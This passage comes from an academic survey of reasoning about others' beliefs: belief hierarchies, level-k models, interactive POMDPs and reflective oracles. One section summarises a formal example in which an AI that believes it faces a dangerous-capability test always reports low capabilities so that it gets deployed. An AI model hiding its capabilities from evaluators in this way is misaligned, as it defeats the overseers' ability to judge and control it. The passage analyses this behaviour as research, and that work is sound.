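Their general theorem concerns rationalizable actions, those that survive when we repeatedly delete every action that is not a best response to any remaining behaviour of the others. For any type in a finite type space, any action that is rationalizable for it, and any number k, there is another type whose first k levels of belief are almost the same but for which that action is the only rationalizable one. The theorem assumes that for every action there are possible facts under which it is best whatever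 the others do. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, objects that this assumption amounts to dropping all common knowledge about payoffs, which in many settings is an unnecessarily demanding test.

A program that keeps finitely many levels of beliefs must therefore assume something about the rest. When several actions are rationalizable, that assumption can determine what the program does, and more data about the levels it keeps may not show whether the assumption is right. When only one action is rationalizable, neither small errors about the other agent's beliefs nor errors at sufficiently high levels change the program's choice. A designer can check which case applies by deleting actions round by round. If a few rounds leave a single action, a few levels are enough.

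One could also count two hierarchies as similar only if they lead to similar behaviour. Hellwig (2016) proves that Mertens and Zamir's continuous match between hierarchies and beliefs also holds under two such stricter notions of similarity. This does not help the program, because under these notions it cannot establish that two hierarchies are similar by comparing any finite number of levels.

### Preferences about beliefs

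In the electronic mail game, the payoffs fit in a small table, and a player's belief hierarchy matters only for predicting what the other player will do. But people also care about beliefs for their own sake. To model this, John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games in 1989, in which a player's utility depends on both what happens and the players' belief hierarchies.

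Guilt is the standard example. Suppose Ana has told Ben that she might visit. Her visit would be worth 10 to him. For her, staying at home is worth 3 more than going, apart from any guilt. Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg, in a 2007 paper on guilt, let a person's guilt grow with the amount by which the other gets less than he expected. If Ben gives probability q to her coming, he expects 10q, and her absence lets him down by that amount. Suppose each unit of his disappointment costs her 0.5. She does not know q, so she uses her own estimate of it, m. Going is worth 0 to her, and staying at home is worth

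3 − 0.5 × 10 × m = 3 − 5m

Staying at home is worth −2 to her if she thinks Ben is certain that she will come, and 3 if she thinks he is certain that she won't. She goes if m, the probability she thinks he assigns to her coming, is above 0.6. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, since she goes if they both expect her to and stays at home if neither does.

No table of outcomes can store this preference, because "Ana stays at home" has no single utility. One extra input, m, is enough here, but an assistant deciding whether to cancel Ana's ticket then needs a belief about m, which is her belief about Ben's belief. In general, the utility may depend on the whole hierarchy of beliefs. By the continuity argument from the section on computability, a program can evaluate such a utility only if, for any given precision, a finite number of levels determines the utility to within that precision.

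Wanting to surprise someone creates a different problem. Suppose Ana wants to arrive on whichever day of the weekend Ben expects less, and her utility is 1 minus the probability he gives to the day she picks. If she plans to come on Saturday and he works this out, she would rather come on Sunday, and vice versa. Tossing a fair coin is the only plan she would have no reason to change if he knew it. An agent who decides alone and cares only about outcomes never needs a coin, because some definite action is always at least as good as tossing one.

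Ana may mind if the assistant asks "Are you sure?" after she has said that she likes trains, because the question shows that the assistant doubts her. The value of a question, calculated earlier for the assistant that was unsure of her tastes, would then have to include what she loses by learning of this doubt.

The timing of the beliefs also matters. In the original theory, the only beliefs that affect utility are those held at the start of the game. In 2009 Battigalli and Dufwenberg extended the theory to include beliefs that players revise during the game. If Ana's guilt depends on what Ben expected at the start, warning him on Friday does not reduce it. If it depends on what he expects at the end, the assistant can raise the value of staying at home from −2 towards 3 by telling Ben that she will probably not come. A designer who gives an assistant preferences that depend on revised beliefs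 therefore also gives it a reason to influence what other people believe.

### The Brandenburger-Keisler paradox

The universal type space seems to contain every belief one agent can have about another. It is complete, meaning that every probability distribution over the facts and the other agent's types is the belief of some type. De Vito reports in *Complete conditional type structures* (2023) that a complete type space can lack some hierarchies of beliefs, but proves that it contains them all if it is compact and beliefs vary continuously with the type. In 2006 Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler showed that completeness has a limit when beliefs are about statements in a sufficiently expressive language.

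Say that Ben assumes a statement if he believes it and everything else he believes follows from it. Now consider this sentence:

Ana believes that Ben assumes that Ana believes that Ben's assumption is wrong.

In the sentence, Ana believes that Ben assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she does believe it is wrong, then what she thinks he assumes is true. She knows her own beliefs, so she must conclude that his assumption is right, which is a contradiction. If she does not believe it is wrong, then what she thinks he assumes is false. She knows this too, so she believes that his assumption is wrong, which is again a contradiction. No type of Ana can fit the sentence, although each part of it seems to make sense.

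If each agent could assume any non-empty set of the other's types, a counting argument would rule out a complete model. Suppose Ana has two types. They form three non-empty sets, so Ben needs three types, one to assume each set. Ana then needs seven types, one for each non-empty set of Ben's types, Ben then needs 127, and so on. Infinitely many types do not help, because a set with more than one member always has more non-empty subsets than members.

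Brandenburger and Keisler proved that requiring a type only for each statement the agents can express does not avoid the problem if the agents can use the same logical language as the theorist who describes them, even though a language has only countably many sentences. Any such model has a hole, a statement that an agent can think about but cannot assume. The universal type space avoids this result because it has a type for every probability distribution, not for every statement that could be written about the other agent. They also found complete models for weaker languages, including one without negation, in which Ana cannot express the thought that Ben's assumption is wrong.

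## Agents that reason to a finite depth about each other

The simplest way to cut off a belief hierarchy is to assume that agents at the lowest level do not reason about others. Agents at each higher level reason only about those at lower levels, so the regress stops.

### Level-k reasoning and the cognitive hierarchy

In the guessing game, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players pick at random, so their guesses average 50. A level-1 player expects this and guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects guesses of 33.3 and picks 22.2, and a level-3 player picks 14.8. As the level rises, the guesses approach 0, which is the game's only equilibrium.

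People do not reason that far. In an experiment that Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, first guesses averaged about 37, with clusters near 33 and 22, and hardly anyone chose the equilibrium, 0. The winning number was two thirds of the average, or about 25, so a level-2 player, who guesses about 22, would have beaten someone who played the equilibrium.

A level-k player assumes that everybody else is exactly one level below. The cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed in 2004, lets each player expect a mixture of all lower levels. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, give the share of players at level k as

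f(k) = e^(−λ) · λᵏ / k!

where λ is the average level. Camerer and his co-authors found that an average of about 1.5 fits data from many games. In that case 22 percent of players are at level 0, 33 percent at level 1, 25 percent at level 2 and the rest higher up. A level-2 player leaves out levels 2 and above, and so believes that 40 percent of the others are at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses 26.7. A level-3 player guesses 23.9, and no player at any level goes below about 22. In this model, deep reasoners stay well above 0 because they expect most other players to be shallow.

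### Interactive POMDPs

The guessing game takes one move and has no hidden state. For longer problems, *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) describes the interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi first published in 2005. An ordinary POMDP can include another agent only as noise in the transition function, so the planner never learns anything about that agent. In an interactive POMDP, agent i has beliefs about interactive states, which are pairs (s, m), where s is a state of the physical world and m is a model of the other agent, j.

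Some models are simple, such as one in which j acts at random or follows a fixed table of responses. Others are types in roughly Harsanyi's sense. A type consists of j's beliefs, its rewards, its possible actions and what it can observe, together with the assumption that j acts optimally given these. Two further assumptions are that neither agent can observe the other's model directly, and that neither can change it except by doing something the other may notice.

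A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents as noise, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and the level-0 models of another agent, j. A level-2 agent has beliefs about the world and j's models up to level 1, and so on.

After acting and receiving an observation, agent i updates its beliefs in four steps:

1. For each model m that it considers possible, it solves j's decision problem to find out what j would have done.
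2. It predicts how the two actions together changed the physical state.
3. It works out what j may have observed, and how j would have revised its own beliefs in each case.
4. It reweights all the resulting pairs by how well they fit what i itself observed.

In symbols,

b′(s′, m′) = c · Σ b(s, m) · Pr(a_j | m) · T(s, a, s′) · O_i(s′, a, o_i) · Pr(m′ | m, a, s′)

The sum runs over the earlier states, j's earlier models and j's actions. Here a is the pair of actions, o_i is i's observation, and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. The last factor is the probability that j observes something that turns model m into m′. Without the two factors about j, this is the usual POMDP update.

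### The tiger game

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with two agents facing two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. An agent receives a payoff of −100 for opening the tiger's door, 10 for opening the other door and −1 for listening, which reveals the tiger's side with 85 percent accuracy. Each agent can also hear, with 90 percent accuracy, whether the other has opened the left door, the right door or neither. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side for the next round. An agent's choice doesn't change the other's payoff in the same round, so it matters to the other only because it may move the tiger.

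Suppose i has no idea where the tiger is and knows that j has none either. An agent this uncertain does best to listen, so i predicts that j will listen and will then consider the left side either 85 or 15 percent likely. Agent i now listens too, and hears a growl on the left and no creaking door. Its new beliefs are:

| | j thinks left is 85% likely | j thinks left is 15% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger on the left | 0.7225 | 0.1275 |
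| Tiger on the right | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |

The top row adds up to 0.85, which is what i would believe if it were alone. The first column adds up to 0.745, so i believes that j probably suspects the left side too.

An agent with one move left should open a door only if it is more than 90 percent sure where the tiger is, because at 90 percent the expected reward for opening is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as for listening. One growl is not enough, but two growls from the same side make an agent 97 percent sure. If both agents listen a second time and i hears another growl on the left, i gives probability 0.745 to j having heard two matching growls. If j has heard them and has one move left, it would open a door, making what i had learned about the tiger's position worthless.

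An agent that treats j as noise cannot make this prediction. In the comparison that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi report, such an agent assumes in every round that j opens each door with probability 0.1. Agent i, which models j, starts with no information about j's beliefs. After listening for one round and hearing a growl but no creak, it predicts that j will open the left door with probability 0.009 and the right with probability 0.025. Modelling j doesn't help when i plans only one move. It helps with two moves because i takes into account how many moves j has left, and with three i also benefits from tracking j's beliefs. The comparison uses a game with two states and three actions per agent, in which i knows everything about j except its beliefs.

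### Why the cost grows with depth

A program solves a finitely nested problem from the bottom up. It first solves the level-0 models as POMDPs, which gives probabilities for what those agents will do. Given these probabilities, the level-1 models can also be solved as POMDPs, and the program continues in this way up to the agent itself. If the program considers M models at each level, a problem of level l requires solving on the order of Mˡ POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about ten at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3. The number grows this way because each model of the other agent contains its own list of models of the first agent, each of which contains another list.

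Each of these POMDPs is already hard to solve. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that the problem is PSPACE-hard with a finite number of moves and undecidable with an infinite number, meaning that no program can solve every case. The same is true of ordinary POMDPs. Nesting increases the number of problems to solve, and this number tends to grow over time because a model of j splits at every step into one version for each thing j may have observed. With infinitely many levels, a program can only approach the right beliefs and plans.

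An agent of finite level l can model others only up to level l − 1, so it may fail to predict an agent that reasons at level l or higher. Raising l does not solve this, because the other agent may still reason more deeply.

### Approximations

Sampling is one way to reduce computation. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, replace an agent's belief with a set of particles, each a guess at the physical state together with a model of the other agent. The program moves every particle forward one step, weights it by how well it fits the new observation, and draws a new set in proportion to the weights. A model of the other agent contains that agent's own particles, so the program repeats the procedure inside each model.

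Representing beliefs with sampled particles concentrates the computation on likely situations, but a possibility that no particle represents is lost until sampling produces it again. The computation still grows exponentially with depth. With 100 particles per set, a level-1 belief takes 100 particles and a level-2 belief takes 100 × 100 = 10,000. Sampling beliefs also does not reduce the number of possible futures, so Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz sample likely observations during planning as well. They say this reduces the problem substantially but does not remove it. Their error bounds cover only one level of nesting.

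Zhu and colleagues save more computation by leaving out private beliefs about the world. In their framework everyone sees the state, and the only unknown is how deeply the others reason. Each level has one fixed policy per agent instead of a branching list of models. An agent one level up can treat the others' fixed policies as part of its environment, so it faces an MDP instead of a POMDP. An agent at level K therefore solves about K MDPs.

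This count applies if each level responds only to the level immediately below. If each level responds to a mixture of all lower levels, as in the cognitive hierarchy, the agent does not know which policy it faces, and the exact problem is a POMDP again. Zhu and colleagues use an older shortcut to avoid solving it. They calculate the value of each action against each lower level, average these values weighted by the probabilities of the levels, and choose the action with the highest average. Such an agent plans as if it would learn the others' level immediately after its next move, so it never gives up reward to find out. It also has to solve the MDPs again whenever its estimate of λ changes.

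The estimate itself is easy to update. The agent starts with a gamma distribution over λ, which has two parameters, a and b, and an average of a/b. After m rounds in which the other agent played at levels k₁ to k_m, the new average is

(a + k₁ + … + k_m) / (b + m)

If a = 3 and b = 2, the agent starts with an estimate of 1.5. After three rounds at levels 2, 3 and 2, the estimate is (3 + 7)/(2 + 3) = 2. The formula requires the agent to know which level produced each round of play, but in many games several levels would choose the same action. The paper reports no experiments, so it does not show how much this matters.

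A program can also learn to predict others from examples. Zhu and colleagues mention a 2018 system that inferred agents' beliefs in small grid worlds but did not use those beliefs to plan among several agents. GR2, a method from 2021, builds a fixed Poisson hierarchy into training and does not revise it during play. With learning, most of the computation happens before the interaction, but the predictions may fail for agents unlike those in training.

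### When the agents disagree about the game itself

In the tiger game, i knew which game j was playing, but an AI system under test may be wrong about what the test is for. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) models such cases with influence diagrams, which are graphs with nodes for chance events, decisions and utilities. Arrows show what depends on what and what each agent observes before it decides. The usual version for several agents assumes that everybody knows the diagram is correct. The paper instead gives each agent a probability distribution over "subjective" diagrams, each of which describes a game and what every agent in it believes about the game.

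In their main example, an AI system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities with probability 0.9. The AI knows its capabilities and reports "high" or "low", and a human then decides whether to deploy it. The AI gets 1 if deployed and −1 if not. The human can see the AI's true capabilities and wants to know whether it is honest. But the AI believes that the human can see only the report and is testing for dangerous capabilities.

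| | The human's actual game | The game the AI believes in |
|---|---|---|
| What the human sees | Capabilities and report | Report only |
| Not deploying | 0 | 0 |
| Deploying gives 1 | If the report is true | If capabilities are low |
| Deploying gives −5 | If the report is false | If capabilities are high |

The human knows what the AI believes, while the AI thinks they both know that its own version is correct. No common prior fits these beliefs. The AI is certain of its version whatever the truth is, so a common prior would have to give the human's version probability 0, but the human is certain of that version.

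In the human's game, it is an equilibrium for the AI to tell the truth and for the human to deploy it exactly when it does. In the AI's game, it is an equilibrium for the AI always to report "low" and for the human to deploy it exactly when it reports "low". The human then learns nothing from the report, but deploying is still worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average.

We expect each agent to follow its own version of the game. An AI with high capabilities reports "low", the human sees that this is false, and the human does not deploy the AI. This outcome is not an equilibrium of the human's game, because the AI would gain 2 by telling the truth. It is not an equilibrium of the AI's game either, because in that game the human cannot see the AI's capabilities and so could not single out false reports.

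Foxabbott and colleagues prove that their games still have Nash equilibria if everything is finite and the agents forget nothing, but they consider these equilibria unrealistic. In equilibrium, each agent's policy must be best according to its own beliefs. The human is certain that the AI's version of the game is false, so the human's policy for that version can be anything, including a coin toss. In one equilibrium, the AI always reports "low" and the human tosses a coin in the AI's version. But the AI believes that the human is playing that version, where the human gets 0.4 from always deploying and only 0.2 from a coin toss. The equilibrium therefore requires the AI to expect irrational behaviour for no reason. Every report is equally good for the AI against a coin toss, so its honest policy is also part of an equilibrium, and the concept hardly restricts what the AI will do.

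### Recursive best response

The alternative in the paper is to cut the beliefs off at a finite depth and work upwards. At the bottom, an agent assumes some fixed behaviour for everybody else, which leaves it with a decision problem of its own. The solution becomes a fixed policy one level up, where the next agent can respond to it. For the evaluation game, Foxabbott and colleagues use three rounds:

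1. The AI thinks that the human expects it to report truthfully. A human with that expectation, in the AI's version of the game, would deploy it exactly when it reports "low".
2. The AI's best response is always to report "low", and it expects to be deployed every time.
3. The human works this out, compares the report with the true capabilities, and deploys the AI only if the report is true.

As we expected, an AI with low capabilities is deployed and an AI with high capabilities is not. The method also requires each agent to assign some probability to every situation it might face, since otherwise its policy wouldn't specify what to do in some of them.

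The answer depends on the behaviour assumed at the bottom level. Suppose the AI thinks the human expects it to always lie. In the AI's version, a human would then deploy it only when it reports "high", so it would always report "high", and the actual human would deploy it only if its capabilities really were high. If the AI instead thinks the human expects random reports, a human in its version would always deploy it, which leaves its own report undetermined. Foxabbott and colleagues say their solution respects common knowledge of rationality, but this holds only above the bottom level, because behaviour at that level is assumed instead of derived. Truthful reporting is a natural starting point, but a designer should check whether others change the prediction.

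### Shallow agents against deeper ones

An agent that reasons more deeply than another can exploit the difference. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) simulates this in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, and both get nothing if the receiver rejects the offer.

The receiver believes that the sender is one of three simple types. One type makes random offers. The other two raise their offers after a rejection, but one wants to keep at least 0.1 for itself and the other at least 0.5. The receiver uses Bayes' rule and quickly works out which type it faces. It rejects low offers from the last two types to get higher ones, but accepts every offer from a random sender, because rejections would not affect that sender's offers.

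A deeper sender can simulate all of this, so it imitates a random sender. It opens with a fairly high offer, which the other two types would hardly ever make, and then offers very little. The receiver never notices, because a random sender is equally likely to make any sequence of offers, so a run of low ones is no evidence against it. On average the sender keeps 40 to 70 percent more than the receiver expects, depending on the sender's threshold.

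The receiver cannot represent such a sender, but it can detect when none of its models fits. Offers from a random sender would total 6 over 12 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1, so a total of 2 would be very suspicious even though every sequence is equally likely. Alon and colleagues add two checks for this. One compares the receiver's total reward with totals from simulated games against each type. The other compresses the list of offers with a standard file-compression program and compares the result with 200 simulated lists. A list that repeats the same low offer compresses too well. If no type passes both checks, the receiver rejects every later offer.

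This also hurts the receiver, but it works as a threat because the deeper sender can foresee it. In the simulations, senders varied their offers more and the gap in income shrank. However, strict checks sometimes flagged senders that really were random, so the receiver gave up good offers. Against the deeper sender with the lower threshold, some settings cut the receiver's reward by more than half compared with no checks. The simulations also assume that the receiver's models are wrong only about depth. In practice, a mismatch might mean that the receiver has misjudged an honest partner's tastes, and the checks cannot distinguish the two cases.

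### Measuring how deeply people and language models reason

A player's choice reveals her depth of reasoning only if we know what she believes about the others. Somebody who guesses 22 in the guessing game may be unable to reason past level 2, or may understand the equilibrium but expect the average guess to be 33. The figure of 1.5 levels from experiments therefore describes how people play and is not an upper limit on what they can work out.

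A further problem in testing language models is that their training text contains the guessing game and its solution, so a model may answer 0 or 22 from memory. Jingru Jia and colleagues (2025) used methods from behavioural game theory to test 22 models on a range of strategic games. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did best in most of the games, and model size alone did not explain the differences. Companies have since replaced these models, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems.

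Other tests use questions about beliefs in stories, such as whether Ana thinks that Ben knows what she wants. Winnie Street and colleagues (2024) used questions with up to six levels of this nesting. GPT-4 did about as well as adults overall and better than them at the sixth level. Critics doubt that such scores measure reasoning about minds. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman gave GPT-3.5 a familiar puzzle about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", but made the bag transparent. The model still answered that a person looking at the bag would believe it held chocolate. Later models may not share this weakness, but the result shows that a correct answer to the familiar version is weak evidence of reasoning about minds.

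Zhu and colleagues object that recent benchmarks, including some with several agents, lack a formal definition of what they test. The models in this section suggest a more exact test. The experimenter could tell the player how the others choose, for example that they all expect random guesses and respond optimally, and replace two thirds in the guessing game with an unfamiliar fraction such as 0.6. The others would then guess 30, and the right answer would be 18. The experimenter could add one level of reasoning at a time to find the depth at which the player starts to make mistakes, without having to guess what it believes about its opponents.

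## Agents that predict each other without a fixed depth

However deeply an agent reasons, another can reason one level deeper. An agent could avoid choosing a depth by starting with a prior over the other agent's possible strategies and updating it as it observes what that agent does. But the other agent may be learning in the same way, so the prior has to include learners like the agent itself.

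### The grain of truth problem

Suppose Ana's assistant looks for a ticket every day, in the morning or in the evening, and the airline's pricing program raises fares at one of the two times. If the assistant searches at the cheaper time, it gets 1 and the pricing program gets 0. Otherwise the payoffs are reversed. Game theorists call this matching pennies. In its only equilibrium, each side chooses between the two times at random each day, with equal probabilities.

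The assistant's prior lists strategies that the pricing program might follow, with a weight for each. If the true strategy has weight w, the prior gives every sequence of fares at least w times the probability that the true strategy gives it. A forecast loses one bit if it gave probability 1/2 to what happened, and two bits if it gave 1/4. If w is 1/1,000, the assistant loses at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, more in total than somebody who knew the true strategy, even if the game never ends, so its forecasts must become nearly as good as that person's.

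A prior that gives the truth positive weight contains a "grain of truth". *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) considers players who repeat one game forever and discount later payoffs. They see each other's moves and know their own payoffs, though not necessarily anyone else's, and each plays a best response to its beliefs. The paper proves that if every player's prior contains a grain of truth, the players eventually predict the future course of play accurately, and their play comes close to that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. They may still be wrong about what would have happened after moves that nobody made.

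The theorem does not explain how the players come to have such beliefs. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, uses matching pennies to show the difficulty. Suppose each side believes the other either tosses a coin every day, always picks the morning or always picks the evening. A best strategy for the assistant is then to search at either time on the first day, see when fares were high, and search at the other time from then on. This strategy is not one of the three, so the pricing program has given it no weight. If the pricing program chooses its strategy in the same way, one side wins every day from the second day on. The loser has seen the winner change its choice once, so it is certain that the winner is tossing a coin and has no reason to change its own strategy.

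Adding more strategies to the lists makes the best responses more complicated too. Nachbar proves that this problem persists for any lists that are "neutral", which means that they meet five conditions:

- They do not depend on the payoffs.
- They treat players and actions alike.
- They include trivial variants of every listed strategy, such as the same strategy with two actions swapped.
- They do not shrink when a player gets more actions.
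- For every strategy that randomizes, they include a deterministic one that makes only choices the random one might make.

The theorem covers two-player repeated games in which neither player has an action that is at least as good as the others whatever the opponent does. If the players are impatient enough, no beliefs let both of them learn to predict every listed strategy and also find a best response on their own lists. In matching pennies, this is true however patient they are.

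This is because, for any deterministic strategy on the assistant's list, some strategy for the pricing program works out each day's search time in advance and raises fares then. By neutrality, that strategy is on the pricing program's list. An assistant that could learn to predict this pricing strategy would stop losing to it, so the original strategy was not a best response. Randomizing does not help, because an agent that maximizes expected utility randomizes between two actions only if they are equally good. A deterministic strategy that picked one of those actions each time would then also be a best response, which the argument above rules out. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalizes the result.

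Small classes of strategies can avoid the problem in some games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the game is repeated, and each player considers only strategies that cooperate until a chosen round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then always defect. The best response to any prior over these strategies is also in this class. According to *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016), this is no longer true if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move.

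### Reflective oracles

If the assistant predicted the pricing program by running a copy of it, and the pricing program did the same to the assistant, neither would ever finish. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed to replace the simulation with a reflective oracle. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions immediately. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the same oracle. It works as follows:

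1. The question names a program T that may toss coins and consult the oracle, an input x, and a fraction p. It asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability above p.
2. If the probability is above p, the oracle answers yes. If it is below p, the oracle answers no.
3. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds. It draws a new answer each time.

Suppose a program T outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for every p below 0.5 and no for every p above 0.7, and it can give either answer in between. In effect, it divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, so every program ends up with output probabilities that add up to 1.

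A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle returns yes with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

- If r is below 1/2, the program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. The oracle must then always answer yes, which makes r equal to 1, a contradiction.
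- If r is above 1/2, the program outputs 1 with probability below 1/2. The oracle must then always answer no, which makes r equal to 0, also a contradiction.
- If r is exactly 1/2, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. The oracle may then answer at random, so r = 1/2 is allowed.

An oracle must be able to randomize its answers to handle this program. The right odds depend on the program's threshold. If the program instead checks whether the probability is above 0.3, the oracle has to answer yes 70 percent of the time.

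The same reasoning gives the equilibrium of matching pennies. Suppose the assistant asks whether the pricing program raises morning fares with probability above one half, and searches in the evening if the answer is yes. The pricing program asks the corresponding question about the assistant and raises fares at the time when the assistant is more likely to search. If the probability of a morning increase were above one half, the assistant would always search in the evening, so the pricing program would never raise morning fares. A probability below one half leads to a similar contradiction, and so does any uneven probability for the assistant. Both programs therefore choose each time with probability one half, although neither generates its own randomness.

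These examples involve one or two questions, but the oracle must answer every question about every program consistently. Suppose we guess a probability of yes for each question, work out how all the programs would behave, and list the answers that the rules would then permit. The guess is consistent if it is among those answers. For the contrary program, a guess below one half permits only 1, a guess above one half permits only 0, and a guess of one half permits everything from 0 to 1, including one half itself. Because the oracle may randomize, the permitted answers to each question always form an unbroken range. A fixed-point theorem, of the kind John Nash used to prove that games have equilibria, therefore guarantees that some guess is consistent for all the questions together.

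### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues use a reflective oracle to build a class of environments and policies in three steps:

1. They list all programs that can toss coins and consult the oracle. The oracle completes the probabilities of those that may not halt. An environment here can contain other agents, and the class includes every computable environment and policy.
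2. They give each environment a positive weight, for example one that halves with each extra bit in its shortest description. A program with access to the oracle can compute forecasts from the weighted mixture, so the mixture is itself in the class.
3. They show that a program with the oracle can act optimally given those forecasts.

The third step has to deal with ties, since a program that waits for a difference between two equal values never stops. The agent therefore uses a further program that outputs 1 with probability

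(V(train) − V(plane) + 1) / 2

where the values lie between 0 and 1. It asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half. If the train is worth 0.6 and the plane 0.5, the probability is 0.55 and the oracle answers yes. If the values are equal, the oracle may give either answer, and both actions are optimal. An agent that plans over the whole class is therefore a member of it, and other agents of the same kind can give it positive weight.

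This does not contradict Nachbar's theorem. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) explain that the class is not neutral, because some of its random policies have no deterministic counterpart in it. Their example is a policy that on day t queries the oracle about what the t-th program on the list would do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so on some day it makes a choice that the contrary policy would never make.

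In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young gave another reason for doubt. Adding small random amounts to the payoffs in matching pennies makes the two actions almost never have exactly equal values. Rational players then do not randomize, so either they fail to predict each other or one could exploit the other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that the random amounts can be arbitrary real numbers, whereas their class is countable. The oracle can also produce exact ties, because it decides how to complete the programs that do not halt. The reply is sound, but it shows that the result depends heavily on the oracle.

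### Convergence and Thompson sampling

If the players know which repeated game they are playing, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem now applies. For any ε above zero, Bayesian players eventually play almost as they would in an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than ε by changing strategy. The players need not know that the others are Bayesian. Leike and colleagues said in 2016 that the theorem applies, but Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the three earlier authors, judge that the 2016 paper neither stated nor proved this fully correctly. They supply an explicit class of strategies and a proof.

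A grain of truth does not guarantee that players learn to play well when they don't know the game. Suppose the pricing program repeats a three-day pattern, raising fares in the morning on the first two days and in the evening on the third, while the assistant always searches in the morning. The assistant wins one day in three, though it could win every day. Leike and colleagues show that certain priors keep both sides behaving this way forever. Each is nearly certain that it would lose all future reward if it did anything else, so it never tries and never learns that the belief is false.

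Thompson sampling avoids this by making the agent explore. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Each stretch must be long enough to include most of the remaining discounted reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the rewards after the first 22 steps make up less than a tenth of the total. Leike and colleagues prove that if all agents use Thompson sampling over the class, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of a best response approaches 1. This holds in any computable game, even if the agents do not know at first that other agents exist.

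The guarantee compares an agent only with the best it could still do, and exploration can cause permanent losses. Suppose the assistant earns 0.3 a day by searching in the morning. It assigns probability 0.99 to the airline permanently blocking it if it searches in the evening, and 0.01 to evening searches being safe and earning 0.8 a day. A Bayesian assistant never searches in the evening. An assistant using Thompson sampling has a 63 percent chance of doing so within 100 draws, and will eventually do so. If the airline blocks it, it earns nothing from then on, but its policy still counts as optimal because no other policy would earn more. The theorem also does not limit how long convergence can take.

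### What a real machine can do

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers. If a program A could compute the oracle's probability of answering yes to within 1/3, a program B could run A on a question about B's own output and then do the opposite of the likelier answer. B tosses no coins, so its output is certain and the oracle must give the correct answer with certainty. An estimate within 1/3 is enough to tell whether that answer is yes or no, so B would do the opposite and the answer would be wrong, which is a contradiction.

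Leike and colleagues show that one reflective oracle is still limit-computable, which means that a program can print a series of guesses that converges to the right answer. Their program searches through tables of possible answers:

1. List all the questions one could ask.
2. At stage k, consider tables that give a probability of yes for each of the first k questions, in multiples of 2⁻ᵏ.
3. Run the programs in those questions for k steps, using the table in place of the oracle, and reject the table if it already breaks a rule.
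4. Extend a table that passes to stage k + 1. If no extension passes, go back and try another table.

Each stage has finitely many tables, so the program returns to it only finitely often and its guesses eventually settle, but an observer can't tell whether they have settled yet. By contrast, a program for a computable utility stops with a guaranteed precision. The search also grows quickly, since ten questions allow 1,025¹⁰, or about 10³⁰, tables. Limit-computability therefore shows that one can approximate these agents in principle, but if a real machine stops after an hour, the precision of its result is not guaranteed.

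All the agents must also use the same oracle. Suppose Ana's and Ben's assistants are deciding whether to book the mountain hotel, which both know is open. Each should book if the other books with probability above 0.6, so each asks the oracle whether that is the case. An oracle that always answers yes to both is consistent, and so is one that always answers no. A shared oracle therefore determines which equilibrium the assistants reach, as well as predicting it. If they used different oracles, Ana's assistant might book when Ben's didn't, and Ana would travel alone.

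Wyeth and colleagues concede that this assumption is hard to justify. They suggest that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. A developer could install the same search program in two assistants, much as it could give them a common prior. The assistants might still disagree if one had run the search for longer.

A forecaster could report all the consistent answers instead of choosing one. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) develops this idea for oracles in another sense, AI systems that only answer questions but whose answers affect events once people act on them. The paper proves that a self-consistent set of estimates always exists, is never empty, and shrinks to a single estimate when the answer does not affect the event. Reporting the whole set avoids an arbitrary choice of forecast, but Ana and Ben would still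 have to agree on what to do.

### Agents that are part of what they predict

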